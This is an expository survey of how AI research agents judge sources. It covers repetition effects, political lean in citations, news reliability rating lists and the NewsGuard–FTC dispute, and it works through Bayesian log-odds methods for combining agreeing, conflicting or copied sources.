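An agent that ranks a government office above a social media user can still accept the user's claim over the government's. Schuster and colleagues showed their models three tables, one from a government source and two identical ones that contradicted it. When two different social media users had each posted a copy, all 13 models switched to the users' version, and the average preference moved by 33.9 percentage points. When the same user's table appeared twice, the shift was almost as large, at 30.0 points. When both users' names stood above a single copy, the shift was only 6.2 points, and the models still favoured the government's table. The shift therefore came mainly from repeating the text, and adding a second name had hardly any effect.

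An instruction to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases it did not restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues then tried training. They made a copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, and trained it to answer as the original would if nothing were repeated. The training minimised

0.2 × D(original, plain ‖ copy, plain) + 0.8 × D(original, plain ‖ copy, repeated)

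where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. "Plain" means a prompt with one table for each version, and "repeated" means the same prompt with one table shown twice. The left-hand term keeps the model's existing preferences in place, and the right-hand term penalises it for changing its answer when it sees a repeat.

The researchers trained the model on newspapers and named people, then tested it on government and social media sources, which were not in the training data. In tests of a government source against a table with no named source, the training and a prompt about credibility together cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. Against social media users, the repetition effect fell by 78.3%.

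This is a good result for one small model in an artificial setting. However, the trained model also gave less extra weight to a table when two different users posted it. That is an improvement if one user copied the other, but it discards evidence if each user checked the fact, and the test can't distinguish the two cases.

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) analysed 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article from another outlet in the sample. They then asked four models to judge false claims about invented people. The table gives the share that each model accepted as true.

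| Model | One report | Three copies from different outlets | Three copies with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but then accepted too few claims. Three copies of one story should count as one report, and it had accepted 64% of claims backed by a single report. When Metales and colleagues let it answer "unsure", it gave that more sensible answer for every claim with the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently, so it might well accept a claim from a press release that three bloggers had put into their own words.

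The effect of repetition depends on the model and the task. Three copies from a single outlet did not make Llama 3.2 accept any claims in this experiment, but a single repeated source swayed it and other models in Schuster and colleagues' test. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) reports that repeating posts in simulated social media feeds clearly raised Qwen2.5-7B's truth ratings, slightly raised Llama-3.1-8B's, and did not measurably raise GPT-5-nano's.

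Research agents may also favour repeated evidence. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran six agents, including OpenAI's and Google's, on DeepHalluBench, their set of 100 tasks chosen because agents often get them wrong. They grouped the retrieved passages by content and checked which groups each agent used. Among the most relevant quarter of the groups, agents ignored 84% of those with few passages and 74% of those with many.

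Zhan and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards repeated information, but part of the gap comes from how they measured it. They count a group as used if the agent drew on any of its passages, so even an agent that picked passages at random would use large groups more often. They also found that agents drew on far fewer passages late in a search, even when the later documents were more relevant. This could reflect a preference for early evidence, though an agent also has less left to find out by then.

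### Statistics that look rigorous

GRADE reviewers lower a rating when they find a flaw in a study. Models often fail to do this, even when they can recognise the flaw. Pradhan and Goley gave six models, including three Claude 4.5 models and GPT-5.4, a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure. In one version, one source described a plausible method and gave valid statistics. In another, the same source described the same method but gave impossible statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. For a share between 50% and 75%, the interval should be about 3.5 to 4 points wide.

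The researchers measured a source's influence by how far the model's estimate moved from the average of the other sources towards that source's figure. In one run, the other sources averaged about 82% and the dissenting analyst claimed 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 planned to estimate 52% to 55%, more than four-fifths of the way to the analyst's figure, even though it had just described the interval as suspicious. Overall, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

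When asked to review the statistics of the claim alone, all six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. They rarely caught an impossible p-value from another scenario, so part of the 74% reflects errors that the models couldn't have found anyway. The interval is more worrying because the models had the ability to catch it and didn't use it.

Pradhan and Goley conclude that warnings in the prompt produce blanket scepticism, but their figures show that some models were more selective. On a scale where 1 means fully adopting the source's estimate, a checklist of the exact errors to look for cut GPT-5.4's reliance on impossible statistics by 0.22 and on valid ones by only 0.04. For Sonnet 4.5 the cuts were 0.45 and 0.30. Writing such a checklist requires knowing the errors in advance. It may work better to have the agent check each source's numbers separately before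 it combines them. A calculator would be preferable for these checks, because the models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed on its own.

Given these results, if a model changes its answer in a test after reading a well-written official page, it is hard to tell whether it responded to the page's official status or to the quality of the writing. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes varying the date, the source's independence and the instructions while keeping the candidate answers fixed. The tester would then count how often the model changed its answer with and without good reason.

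### Political leaning

Several studies have found that models cite left-leaning American news outlets more often than right-leaning ones. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, collected pairs of left- and right-leaning articles about 1,340 events of 2024 and asked five models to answer a question from each pair, with citations. They scored each model by subtracting its citations to right-leaning articles from its citations to left-leaning ones and dividing by the total. GPT-4o scored 9.15%, which means about 55 of every 100 citations went to the left-leaning article. The other models scored between 5% and 11%.

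The outlet's name caused most of this lean. Dai and colleagues removed the names in one test and swapped them between articles in another, and concluded that the models favoured left-leaning outlets rather than left-leaning text. The models could identify an outlet's politics almost perfectly from its name but did poorly when given only the article. Simple instructions to avoid bias made the lean worse.

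Khan and colleagues found similar results when models chose among left, centre and right articles on 3,855 events. The models chose right-leaning articles more often when these appeared under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, and telling the models not to favour any source had little effect. Smaller models showed weaker preferences, possibly because they contain less information about the outlets.

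Citation counts from real searches are harder to interpret. In the 366,000 citations analyzed in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, news citations leaned left and few went to low-quality outlets. That study rates an outlet's leaning by whether Democrats or Republicans share its links, so the rating describes the audience, not the reporting. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and Claude mostly cited outlets such as the *Washington Post* and CNN. The lean was less clear for Gemini, but 99.4% of its citations fell outside the ten outlets in the study, leaving almost none to judge its lean by.

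The news available to agents may explain some of the political lean. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) notes that many widely trusted American outlets are classed as left-leaning, so a system that looked only for trusted outlets would also lean left. Publishers also limit what agents can read. The think tank FDD (2026) cites a public relations firm's finding that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their pages.

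The number of articles available from each side can't explain the results of Dai and colleagues, because each model received one left-leaning and one right-leaning article, but the outlets' reputations for accuracy could. Testing that would require comparing left- and right-leaning outlets with equally good records, which neither experiment did. Builders are also unlikely to learn much from user ratings, because *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* found no significant relation between the leaning or quality of the cited outlets and which answers people preferred.

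### Background knowledge or prejudice

A model's preference for a source is sound when it supplies relevant information that the page lacks, but it becomes prejudice if it persists after the page has supplied that information or if it follows something unrelated to accuracy. The NEJM result looks sound by this standard because the preference follows the journal's expertise. The 96% isn't a sign of excessive trust, because even a slight and justified preference can decide nearly every comparison when two papers are otherwise equal and the model has to pick one.

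A preference that outweighs better content, like the one Song and colleagues found in web searches, is more worrying. The same team showed how training can produce such a preference. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products labeled with invented retailer names, and put one name on the better product 80% of the time. When both products met the request equally well, the models picked that retailer in 70% to 75% of pairs. The name had been a useful clue in training, but it adds nothing once the product descriptions show a tie. When the team balanced the names in training, the models chose each retailer about half the time.

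Agents also use a retailer's reputation to guess missing facts. When a user wanted a low price and the listing had no price, agents sometimes reasoned that a favoured shop is usually cheap, which is reasonable if the shop is in fact cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both products lowered the favoured shop's share of choices for all five models in this test, by 3 to 28 percentage points. Telling the models that the web address had nothing to do with the price barely changed their choices. Builders will therefore probably reduce this reliance on reputation more by fetching the missing fact than by telling the model to ignore the shop's name.

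Broad instructions to be less trusting may make an agent harder to mislead, but they also risk making it harder to correct. Shapira and colleagues found that prompts telling models not to defer to the user also made them less willing to follow credible sources, even though the prompts mentioned only the user.

The preference for government sources can be sound or prejudiced. Schuster and colleagues asked about facts such as birth dates, for which a civil registry is a good source. They also warn that interest groups can capture institutions, and that people on the margins of society are sometimes more credible than the official account. If the question is how many people the police injured at a protest, the government is reporting on itself, and hospital records or a witness's video may deserve a higher first rating.

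## Who makes reliability lists and how far they agree

A builder who doesn't want to rely on a model's own preferences can start from a rating list, a table that gives publishers or web domains a reliability score or class. The best-known lists cover news. Their scores describe how a publisher works at least as much as how often it is right, so no score is the probability that a statement is true.

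### How the lists are made

NewsGuard is an American company that employs journalists to rate news sites. According to its *Website Rating Process and Criteria* (last updated April 2026), a site gets either all or none of the points for each of nine criteria.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish seriously false or misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
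| Corrects errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Names the people in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers | 5 |

NewsGuard calls a site with all 100 points highly credible, one with 75 to 99 generally credible, one with 60 to 74 credible with exceptions, and one with fewer than 60 unreliable. If a site seems likely to fail a criterion, the analyst asks the publisher for comment before the rating appears. NewsGuard publishes the reply and later complaints, but it decides itself whether to change a score. Publishers can also change their practices and ask for a new review. Nearly a quarter of rated sites have changed something to get a higher score, according to NewsGuard's *Updates to Ratings*. Some of those changes, such as naming the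 owner, raise a site's score without making its articles more accurate. NewsGuard sells its ratings, and its customers have included advertisers who don't want to appear next to false stories.

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) is a smaller operation that asks readers for donations and sells an ad-free version of its site. Contractors and volunteers help with the research, and one "primary editor" has the final say. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* gives this formula for factual reporting, in which each part runs from 0 (best) to 10 (worst):

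score = 0.40 × failed fact checks + 0.25 × sourcing + 0.25 × transparency + 0.10 × one-sidedness

The first part counts failures over five years, and ten or more earn the worst mark. The count isn't adjusted for how much an outlet publishes, so a newspaper that prints 200 stories a day is treated like a weekly. A site that fact-checkers have never looked at can get a perfect mark. MBFC's reviewers also read at least ten headlines and five full stories. If one story in ten contained a serious error, five stories picked at random would all be free of serious errors 59% of the time. A publisher who disagrees can send evidence of a factual error, which MBFC promises to correct if the evidence is credible.

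Ad Fontes Media, which sells its ratings to advertisers and other customers, scores individual articles and places each publisher on a chart with axes for reliability and political bias. The company says that three analysts rate each article, discuss any differences and average their scores, and that larger panels sometimes rate articles with outlying scores. It also says that the chart is itself biased.

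Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a public list of "perennial sources", sources whose reliability they have debated repeatedly. They sort these into classes ranging from generally reliable to deprecated. Anyone, including the publisher, can appeal a classification by opening a new discussion. The classes reflect whether an encyclopedia should cite a source, and many excellent sources are missing from the list because nobody has questioned them.

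Google pays thousands of people to rate search results using a long public manual that covers the experience, expertise, authority and trustworthiness behind a page. The manual sets a higher standard for subjects such as health and money. Google uses the ratings to test changes to its search engine, and they don't directly change a site's ranking. Google doesn't publish the scores, so publishers have no score to appeal, and people building research agents can copy the method but not the results.

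### One publisher on two scales

NewsGuard has rated Fox News more favorably than MBFC has. In 2019, Fox received NewsGuard's green check despite failing three of the nine criteria, according to the media education site News Literacy Matters (2019). MBFC now uses Fox as its example of a strongly right-leaning source and classes it as "Questionable". The ratings are years apart, and NewsGuard may well score Fox differently today, but the two methods would produce different results even on the same day.

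NewsGuard deducts no points for being conservative, but it deducts 12.5 if a site presents opinion as news or hides its point of view. MBFC includes political leaning in its overall credibility rating, which awards up to ten points: four for factual reporting, three for lack of bias, two for traffic and one for having existed for ten years. A source in the "Questionable" class gets none of the three points for lack of bias. Fox would still get three points for its traffic and age, which is enough for medium credibility whatever its factual record. But MBFC automatically gives every questionable source a low rating, so an editor's choice of category overrides the point total.

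Even more oddly, MBFC's overall credibility rating can depend on how free the press is in a newspaper's country, as its own worked example for the *Bangkok Post* shows. The paper gets one point for a "mixed" factual record, two for a mild political lean, two for traffic and one for age, and loses one because Thailand restricts the press. The total is five, which is medium credibility. In a freer country, the same paper with the same factual record would get six, which MBFC calls high credibility. A builder who wants to predict whether a statement is true should therefore use MBFC's factual rating and ignore the overall one.

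NewsGuard's scores can also mislead. A site that publishes serious falsehoods loses 22 points and will probably lose the 18 for responsible reporting too. If it passes everything else, it scores 60 and counts as credible with exceptions. A site that publishes nothing false can score 50 and count as unreliable if it never issues corrections, mixes opinion with news, hides its owner and editor, and doesn't sign its articles or label its advertising. The first case is probably rare, because a site that misleads its readers will usually fail on corrections or headlines as well. Even so, an agent shouldn't treat a score of 60 as a reliability of 0.6.

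### Why the lists agree

Despite these differences, the lists put sites in a similar order. Hause Lin and colleagues published the best-known comparison in *PNAS Nexus* in 2023. Yang and Menczer (2023) report in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* that Lin's team compared six sets of ratings, including those of NewsGuard, MBFC and Ad Fontes, found them highly consistent, and merged them into one list of 11,520 sites. MBFC changed its method in 2025 and NewsGuard updated its criteria in 2026, so agreement today could be higher or lower.

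Researchers often measure this kind of agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of sites and d is the difference between a site's positions on the two lists. Two lists of five sites that differ only in swapping the top two have a correlation of 0.9. The measure ignores where each list draws its line. One rater could approve nine sites in ten and another one in ten, and their correlation would still be 1 if they ranked the sites in the same order.

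Raters may agree because they all recognise accuracy, but they also share source material. The Iffy Index of Unreliable Sources, one of the six sets, takes its entries from MBFC's ratings, so its agreement with MBFC isn't independent confirmation. MBFC in turn relies on outside fact-checkers, whose work other raters presumably read too. Raters also share ideas about good journalism. NewsGuard's score and MBFC's factual score both give a quarter of their weight to transparency, such as saying who owns the site and who writes for it. The two lists would therefore agree to some extent even if neither rater could tell true stories from false ones.

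Some critics suspect that the shared assumption is political. Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* counts 1,231 low-credibility sources on the right and 527 on the left. The gap could mean that the right has more unreliable sites or that the raters are harder on right-wing sites. An experiment by Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, which Yang and Menczer summarise, provides better evidence. Members of the public rated news sources in line with their own politics, but the combined ratings of both sides correlated strongly with experts' ratings. This makes it less likely that the experts' ratings are just one side's opinion, though people on both sides may have been relying on the same reputations.

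An outside measure of accuracy would settle the matter, and MBFC has one for polling firms. It bases their factual ratings on grades that reflect how accurate their past polls were. To do the same for newspapers, somebody would have to check randomly chosen statements from each one without knowing which newspaper they came from.

### What the lists leave out

NewsGuard rates more than 7,500 sites, according to an undated help page from Microsoft, which shows the ratings in a search tool for students. These sites account for about 95% of the news and information shared online in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Italy. That figure covers only five countries and is weighted by sharing, while a research agent often needs a page that hardly anybody shares. MBFC rates more than 10,000 sources but describes its method as tailored mainly to American politics. A builder working in a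 smaller language may have to use whatever list exists, as the Icelandic service did with a doctoral student's list.

Raters also have trouble with publishers in repressive countries. NewsGuard admits that excellent sites there may lose five points for withholding their writers' names to protect them. MBFC takes off one or two points for the country's lack of press freedom, and its published formula makes no exception for an independent paper that defies the censors.

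Small specialist sites are mostly missing from reliability lists, and NewsGuard's criteria don't suit them well. To meet its corrections criterion, an established site generally has to have published at least one correction a year. That is sensible for a daily newspaper, which will certainly have made mistakes, but a statistician who writes ten careful posts a year might have nothing to correct and would lose 12.5 points.

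NewsGuard doesn't score platforms, which it defines as sites that mainly host users' own material with little vetting. That definition seems to fit Reddit and YouTube, which dominate some agents' search results. In the supplement example, a news list would probably omit the regulator and the three blogs. Microsoft tells students that an unrated site isn't necessarily a bad one, and an agent that treats missing ratings as low ones will discard most specialist sites.

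Lists also go out of date. When Yang and Menczer looked for Lin's 11,520 sites in a ranking of the 5.5 million most popular websites, they found only 7,523. They treated the rest as inactive, though some may just have too few visitors to make the ranking.

### Language models as raters

A model can rate any site in seconds, so accurate ratings from models would solve the coverage problem. In a 2025 revision of their paper, Yang and Menczer gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta only the addresses of those 7,523 sites. They asked the models to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or to answer −1 if the site was unfamiliar, and compared the ratings with Lin's merged list.

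On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with each other but 0.50 with the human experts' ratings. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, which fit these ratings only roughly, a model and the experts would put about two in three random pairs of sites in the same order, and two models would do so for about four in five. Guessing would get one in two.

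Yang and Menczer suspect that the models agree because they learned from much of the same text and are summarising what other people wrote about each outlet. If so, asking three models instead of one adds little independent evidence, just as a list copied from MBFC adds little to MBFC's own. The 0.50 may also overstate how well the models judge outlets, since MBFC's ratings are public and the models have probably read some of them.

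Among models from the same company, the larger ones declined to rate sites more often, and the smaller ones made more obvious mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. An agent answering a medical question could easily repeat this error. All the models had more trouble recognising unpopular sites, which are also the ones missing from the human lists. When Prama and Islam (2025) tested models on the 20 most popular news outlets in Bangladesh, larger models again often declined to give ratings, and smaller ones were more likely to make things up.

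Yang and Menczer tested for political skew by subtracting the experts' rating of each site from the model's, then comparing outlets whose links are shared mostly by Democrats with those shared mostly by Republicans. In seven of the nine models, the difference significantly favoured the left-leaning outlets. The method may understate the skew, because the experts rated the left-leaning outlets higher to begin with. A rater who only partly agrees with the experts will tend to fall short of their high ratings and exceed their low ones, which should have favoured the right-leaning outlets. All nine models favoured right-leaning outlets when told they were Republican. Telling them they were independent brought their ratings slightly closer to the experts'.

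These models date from 2024, and those of late 2026 may have learned about far more sites. But more capable models didn't reliably do better in this test. OpenAI's o1-mini, which was built for reasoning, was among the worst, and the older GPT-3.5 matched the average. Letting models look things up seems more promising, since Yang and Menczer tested only what the models had learned about an address in training. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, propose having a model retrieve outside information and consult other models before giving its final rating. For example, an agent could read a site's ownership page and corrections before rating it, though a dishonest publisher can write those pages too.

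### What AI developers disclose

The large AI companies publish general principles about sources. In its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to represent significant viewpoints from reliable sources. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites. Neither document lists which sites are reliable or unreliable. More specific advice appears in technical guides, such as OpenAI's sample instructions for deep research.

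Yang and Menczer cite leaked system prompts, the hidden instructions a company gives its model, that suggest several products consider source quality when they search. The companies haven't confirmed that the prompts are genuine. Outsiders also can't tell from a prompt how the model applies a word like "credible", or whether a rating list affects the search results before the model sees them. A publisher who drops out of an AI system's answers therefore knows less about why than a publisher with a bad NewsGuard score, who can read NewsGuard's reasons and reply.

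### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, a dispute over news ratings has reached the courts. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, now chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media. In May 2025 the FTC demanded the company's records on its ratings, methods and communications. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then sued in February 2026, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for journalism that the Constitution protects. The FTC denies that its demand was retaliation.

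The FTC mainly alleges that the big advertising agencies colluded instead of competing, by agreeing on common "brand safety" standards that cut off money to disfavoured political views. In April 2026 the agencies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu settled, and the FTC then withdrew its demand to NewsGuard as no longer necessary. The FTC says Havas, the last of the six largest agencies, later accepted a similar order, which a court has since approved.

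The settlements may hurt NewsGuard more than the demand for records did. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) bars WPP's American media business for ten years from using lists that sort publishers by the truthfulness of their news or by a third party's journalistic standards. The business may use such a list if an advertiser expressly asks for it, but may not offer that list to other clients. WPP admitted no wrongdoing. The FTC's complaint is about collusion, but the order also limits what one ad agency may decide alone.

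The day after NewsGuard objected that the settlements worsened its position, Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the FTC's measures for the time being, because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and its lawyer argued the case on October 6, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeal judges also pressed him on what harm the company had suffered. The judges had apparently not ruled by early December.

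The settlements don't decide whether the agencies colluded or, as a separate question, whether NewsGuard's ratings are accurate. The WPP order covers only ad buying, so an AI company can still license the ratings. But a rater that loses its largest customers may have to rate fewer sites. In July 2026 the FTC was also collecting comments on a draft policy statement about AI accuracy. Mike Masnick, a harsh critic of the agency, described the draft on the blog Techdirt as a way to punish "woke" answers.

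### Who should decide

The simplest arrangement is for each AI company to keep its own central list. The company can test the list on its own product and fix mistakes quickly, and the list protects the many users who never change a setting. But a single bad judgement affects every user. Einarsson and colleagues also warn that scrutinising sources can gradually become editorial control, which readers may not want from a software company or a government.

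Labels from an independent rater keep that power out of the AI company's hands and give publishers written reasons they can dispute. There is some evidence that labels work on people. *Displaying News Source Trustworthiness Ratings Reduces Sharing Intentions for False News Posts* (Celadin, Capraro and colleagues, 2023) found that Americans who saw ratings of news sources were less willing to share false headlines. But an independent rater still depends on its customers, and the NewsGuard case shows how a government can pressure a rater by restricting those customers.

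A community list such as Wikipedia's doesn't depend on customers, and anyone can read the arguments behind a rating. But the people who take part in those arguments aren't a random sample. A persistent group can keep arguing until everyone else gives up, and a source that no volunteer cares about may never be properly discussed.

Einarsson and colleagues describe letting users restrict the domains as a lighter alternative to having the company decide. This avoids the need for a single authority, and it works well for a specialist who knows the field. Other users may choose sources they already agree with, and the person asking about the supplement may be asking because a blogger recommended it. An agent could reduce that risk by following the user's list while reporting that it excluded a regulator's review.

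## Combining sources that agree, disagree or copy each other

The agent has to combine several rated sources into one answer. For a yes-or-no claim, it can use an exact rule if the ratings are right and the sources make mistakes independently. The second condition causes most of the problems, because web writers often copy each other.

### From reliability to weight

The rule comes from Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a claim in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

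odds after the reports = odds before the reports × P(reports | claim true) / P(reports | claim false)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the sources are independent, the agent can work out a ratio for each one and multiply them. Sources are independent if, once the truth is fixed, one source's answer gives no clue to another's. Independent sources can still agree often because they are often right. Barnett (2019) points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who each answer correctly five times in six will agree at least two-thirds of the time.

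Take a source with reliability r that is equally accurate whether the claim is true or false. Its author says yes with probability r if the claim is true and 1 − r if it is false, so a yes multiplies the odds by r/(1 − r). That makes 19 for a source rated 0.95 and 2.33 for one rated 0.7. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and each source then adds a log-odds weight to the side it supports:

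weight = ln(r / (1 − r))

In the supplement example, the regulator's weight is 2.94 and each blog's is 0.85, so the regulator should count about three and a half times as much as one blog. A source rated 0.5 has a weight of zero, and one rated below 0.5 has a negative weight, so a yes from it is evidence that the answer is no.

Weights rise steeply near the top of the reliability scale. Raising a source's reliability from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 1.65 to its weight, nearly the combined weight of two blogs rated 0.70, while raising one of those blogs to 0.74 adds only 0.20. A rating list that puts all its best publishers in one class therefore hides important differences between them.

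### The best way to take a vote

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, reached the same weights from a different problem. They considered a group whose members want the same outcome but differ in their ability to judge what will achieve it, such as the three department heads who run a firm. The group is most likely to decide correctly if it uses a weighted majority vote, with each member's weight proportional to the logarithm of their odds of being right.

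*The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, a follow-up by the same pair, lists the assumptions: the members' abilities are known, their preferences are identical, they vote independently, and the two options are symmetric. A research agent can't count on any of these. Its reliability ratings are estimates, a seller doesn't want what the reader wants, and the bloggers may have copied each other. The options aren't symmetric if most supplements don't work, or if wrongly recommending one does more harm than wrongly dismissing it.

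Unequal starting odds are the easiest of these problems to fix. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) keeps the same weights but requires a larger majority for the less likely option. In Bayes' theorem, this means adding the logarithm of the prior odds to the total. If one in ten such supplements works, this adds −2.20 to the total for yes, the same effect as about two and a half blogs siding with the regulator.

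Weighting can improve on simpler rules, as Shapley and Grofman show with a group of five independent voters, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. Following one of the best voters gives the right answer 90% of the time, a simple majority 87.7%, and a weighted vote 92.7%. In this group, the weighted vote follows the two best voters when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't, so even the weak voters improve the result.

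In other groups the weak voters don't affect the result. With three voters who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the best rule is to ignore the first two, because their combined weight is smaller than the third voter's. If the 55% voter improves to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority, even though the other two voters' weights stay the same, since each weight depends only on that voter's own reliability.

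### The supplement case worked out

Suppose the agent starts from even odds that the supplement lowers blood pressure. The three blogs multiply the odds that it does by 2.33 × 2.33 × 2.33, or 12.7, and the regulator multiplies the odds that it doesn't by 19. The odds that it doesn't are therefore 19 to 12.7, a probability of about 60%.

| Method | Answer | Support for that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Count pages | Yes | 3 of 4 pages |
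| Add the raw reliabilities | Yes | 69% of the total |
| Follow only the best source | No | 95% |
| Log-odds weights, three independent blogs | No | 60% |
| Log-odds weights, second and third blogs each copy the first with probability 0.5 | No | 83% |
| Log-odds weights, all three blogs repeat one press release | No | 89% |
| Log-odds weights, four independent blogs | Yes | 61% |

Adding raw reliabilities gives far too much weight to weak sources. A coin flip would contribute 0.5, more than half as much as the regulator.

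Small changes in the reliability estimates can reverse the 60% result. If the blogs' reliability is 0.73 instead of 0.70, or the regulator's is 0.92 instead of 0.95, the answer changes to yes. Nobody knows the reliability of a health blog to within three percentage points, so an agent that gets 60% from this calculation should tell the user that the sources conflict and that neither side clearly wins.

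Copying affects the result much more than small errors in the ratings do. If all three bloggers took their claim from one press release and would have repeated it whether or not it was true, their three reports count as one. The odds are then 19 to 2.33 in favor of "no", a probability of 89%.

In the middle case, suppose the second blogger copies the first blogger half the time and otherwise investigates separately. The first has said yes. If the supplement works, the second will say yes with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.85. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.65. The second blog therefore multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.65, or 1.31, instead of 2.33. If the third blogger also copies only the first, and just as often, the three blogs together multiply the odds by 2.33 × 1.31 × 1.31, or about 4. The regulator's factor of 19 in the other direction outweighs this, and the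 probability that the supplement doesn't work is 83%.

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) uses a quicker approximation, multiplying a source's weight by the probability that it provided its answer independently. A blogger who copies half the time gets half the weight, and the result for the supplement is 78% instead of 83%. This still gives the copied blogs too much weight, but it is much more accurate than treating them as independent.

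If all three blogs belong to sellers whose praise has a likelihood ratio of 1.03, as in the earlier example, together they multiply the odds of yes by only 1.10. The probability of no is then about 95%, even if none of the sellers has read the others' blogs.

### Questions with more than two answers

Many questions have dozens of possible answers, such as the year a footbridge opened. Dong and colleagues handle these by assuming one true value and n false ones, with a source that errs equally likely to give any of the false ones. A source then gives the true value with probability r and each particular false value with probability (1 − r)/n. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is the new weight:

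weight = ln(nr / (1 − r))

With n = 1 this is the yes-or-no weight. As n grows, agreement becomes stronger evidence, because sources that err independently seldom arrive at the same wrong answer. Suppose a town archive rated 0.95 dates a footbridge to 1931, two travel sites rated 0.7 date it to 1929, and there are nine plausible wrong years. The archive has a weight of 5.14 and the two sites have 6.09 together, so 1929 is the more likely answer, with a probability of 71%. On a yes-or-no question, the archive's answer would be more likely than the two sites' answer, with a probability of 78%.

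This result depends heavily on the assumption that all false values are equally likely. If 1929 is the date on the building contract, a careless writer could easily give it by mistake, and two writers could do so without seeing each other's work. Dong and colleagues allow for this in an extension of their model by replacing 1/n with the probability that two wrong sources give the same false value. If nearly everyone who gets the bridge's date wrong says 1929, that probability is close to 1 and the archive again outweighs the two sites. An agent should therefore check whether there is an obvious way to get the answer wrong before it gives much weight to two sites agreeing.

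### When it is better to follow one source

Instead of calculating weights, a builder could rank the sources and have the agent always follow the highest-ranked one that answers the question. Ranking can't beat log-odds weighting when the ratings are correct and the sources are independent, but it can easily beat it when those conditions fail.

Over a long series of similar questions, an agent that weights the regulator and the four blogs by log-odds overrules the regulator only when all four blogs contradict it. If the blogs are independent, the agent is right 95.4% of the time, 0.4 percentage points more than the 95% it would get by following the regulator alone. If the blogs all copy one original but the agent treats them as independent, they always agree, so the agent always sides with them. It is then right only 70% of the time, 25 points less than if it had followed the regulator.

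Ranking is the safer choice when one source is far better than the rest and the agent can't tell where the others got their information. It also only requires the agent to know which source is best, not by how much. Weighting is more useful when several good sources are about equally reliable, as with Shapley and Grofman's two 90% voters, because the weaker sources can break ties between them.

With the regulator and three independent blogs, ranking and weighting always give the same answer, because the regulator's weight exceeds the combined weight of the blogs. But ranking gives a confidence of 95% when the correct figure is 60%. An agent could reasonably take its answer from the best source and use the weights to decide how firmly to state it.

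### When an implausible claim should lower trust in its source

So far the source ratings have stayed fixed while the agent weighed the claim. But if a website announces that a vitamin cures diabetes, most people would trust the website less, and they might also think the claim very slightly more likely to be true than before. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a model that updates both beliefs together. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes and tests the model.

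In the model a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, which says yes with probability a whatever the truth is. The agent doesn't know which kind it has. It starts with a probability t that the source is reliable and a probability h that the claim is true. After the source says yes,

new trust = ht / (ht + (1 − t)a)

new probability of the claim = h(t + (1 − t)a) / (h(t + (1 − t)a) + (1 − h)(1 − t)a)

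A reliable source reports yes only when the claim is true, so the agent expects a yes from it with probability h. The agent expects a yes from a randomiser with probability a. By the formula for trust, a yes lowers the agent's trust in the source whenever h is smaller than a, because a randomiser is then more likely than a reliable source to report yes.

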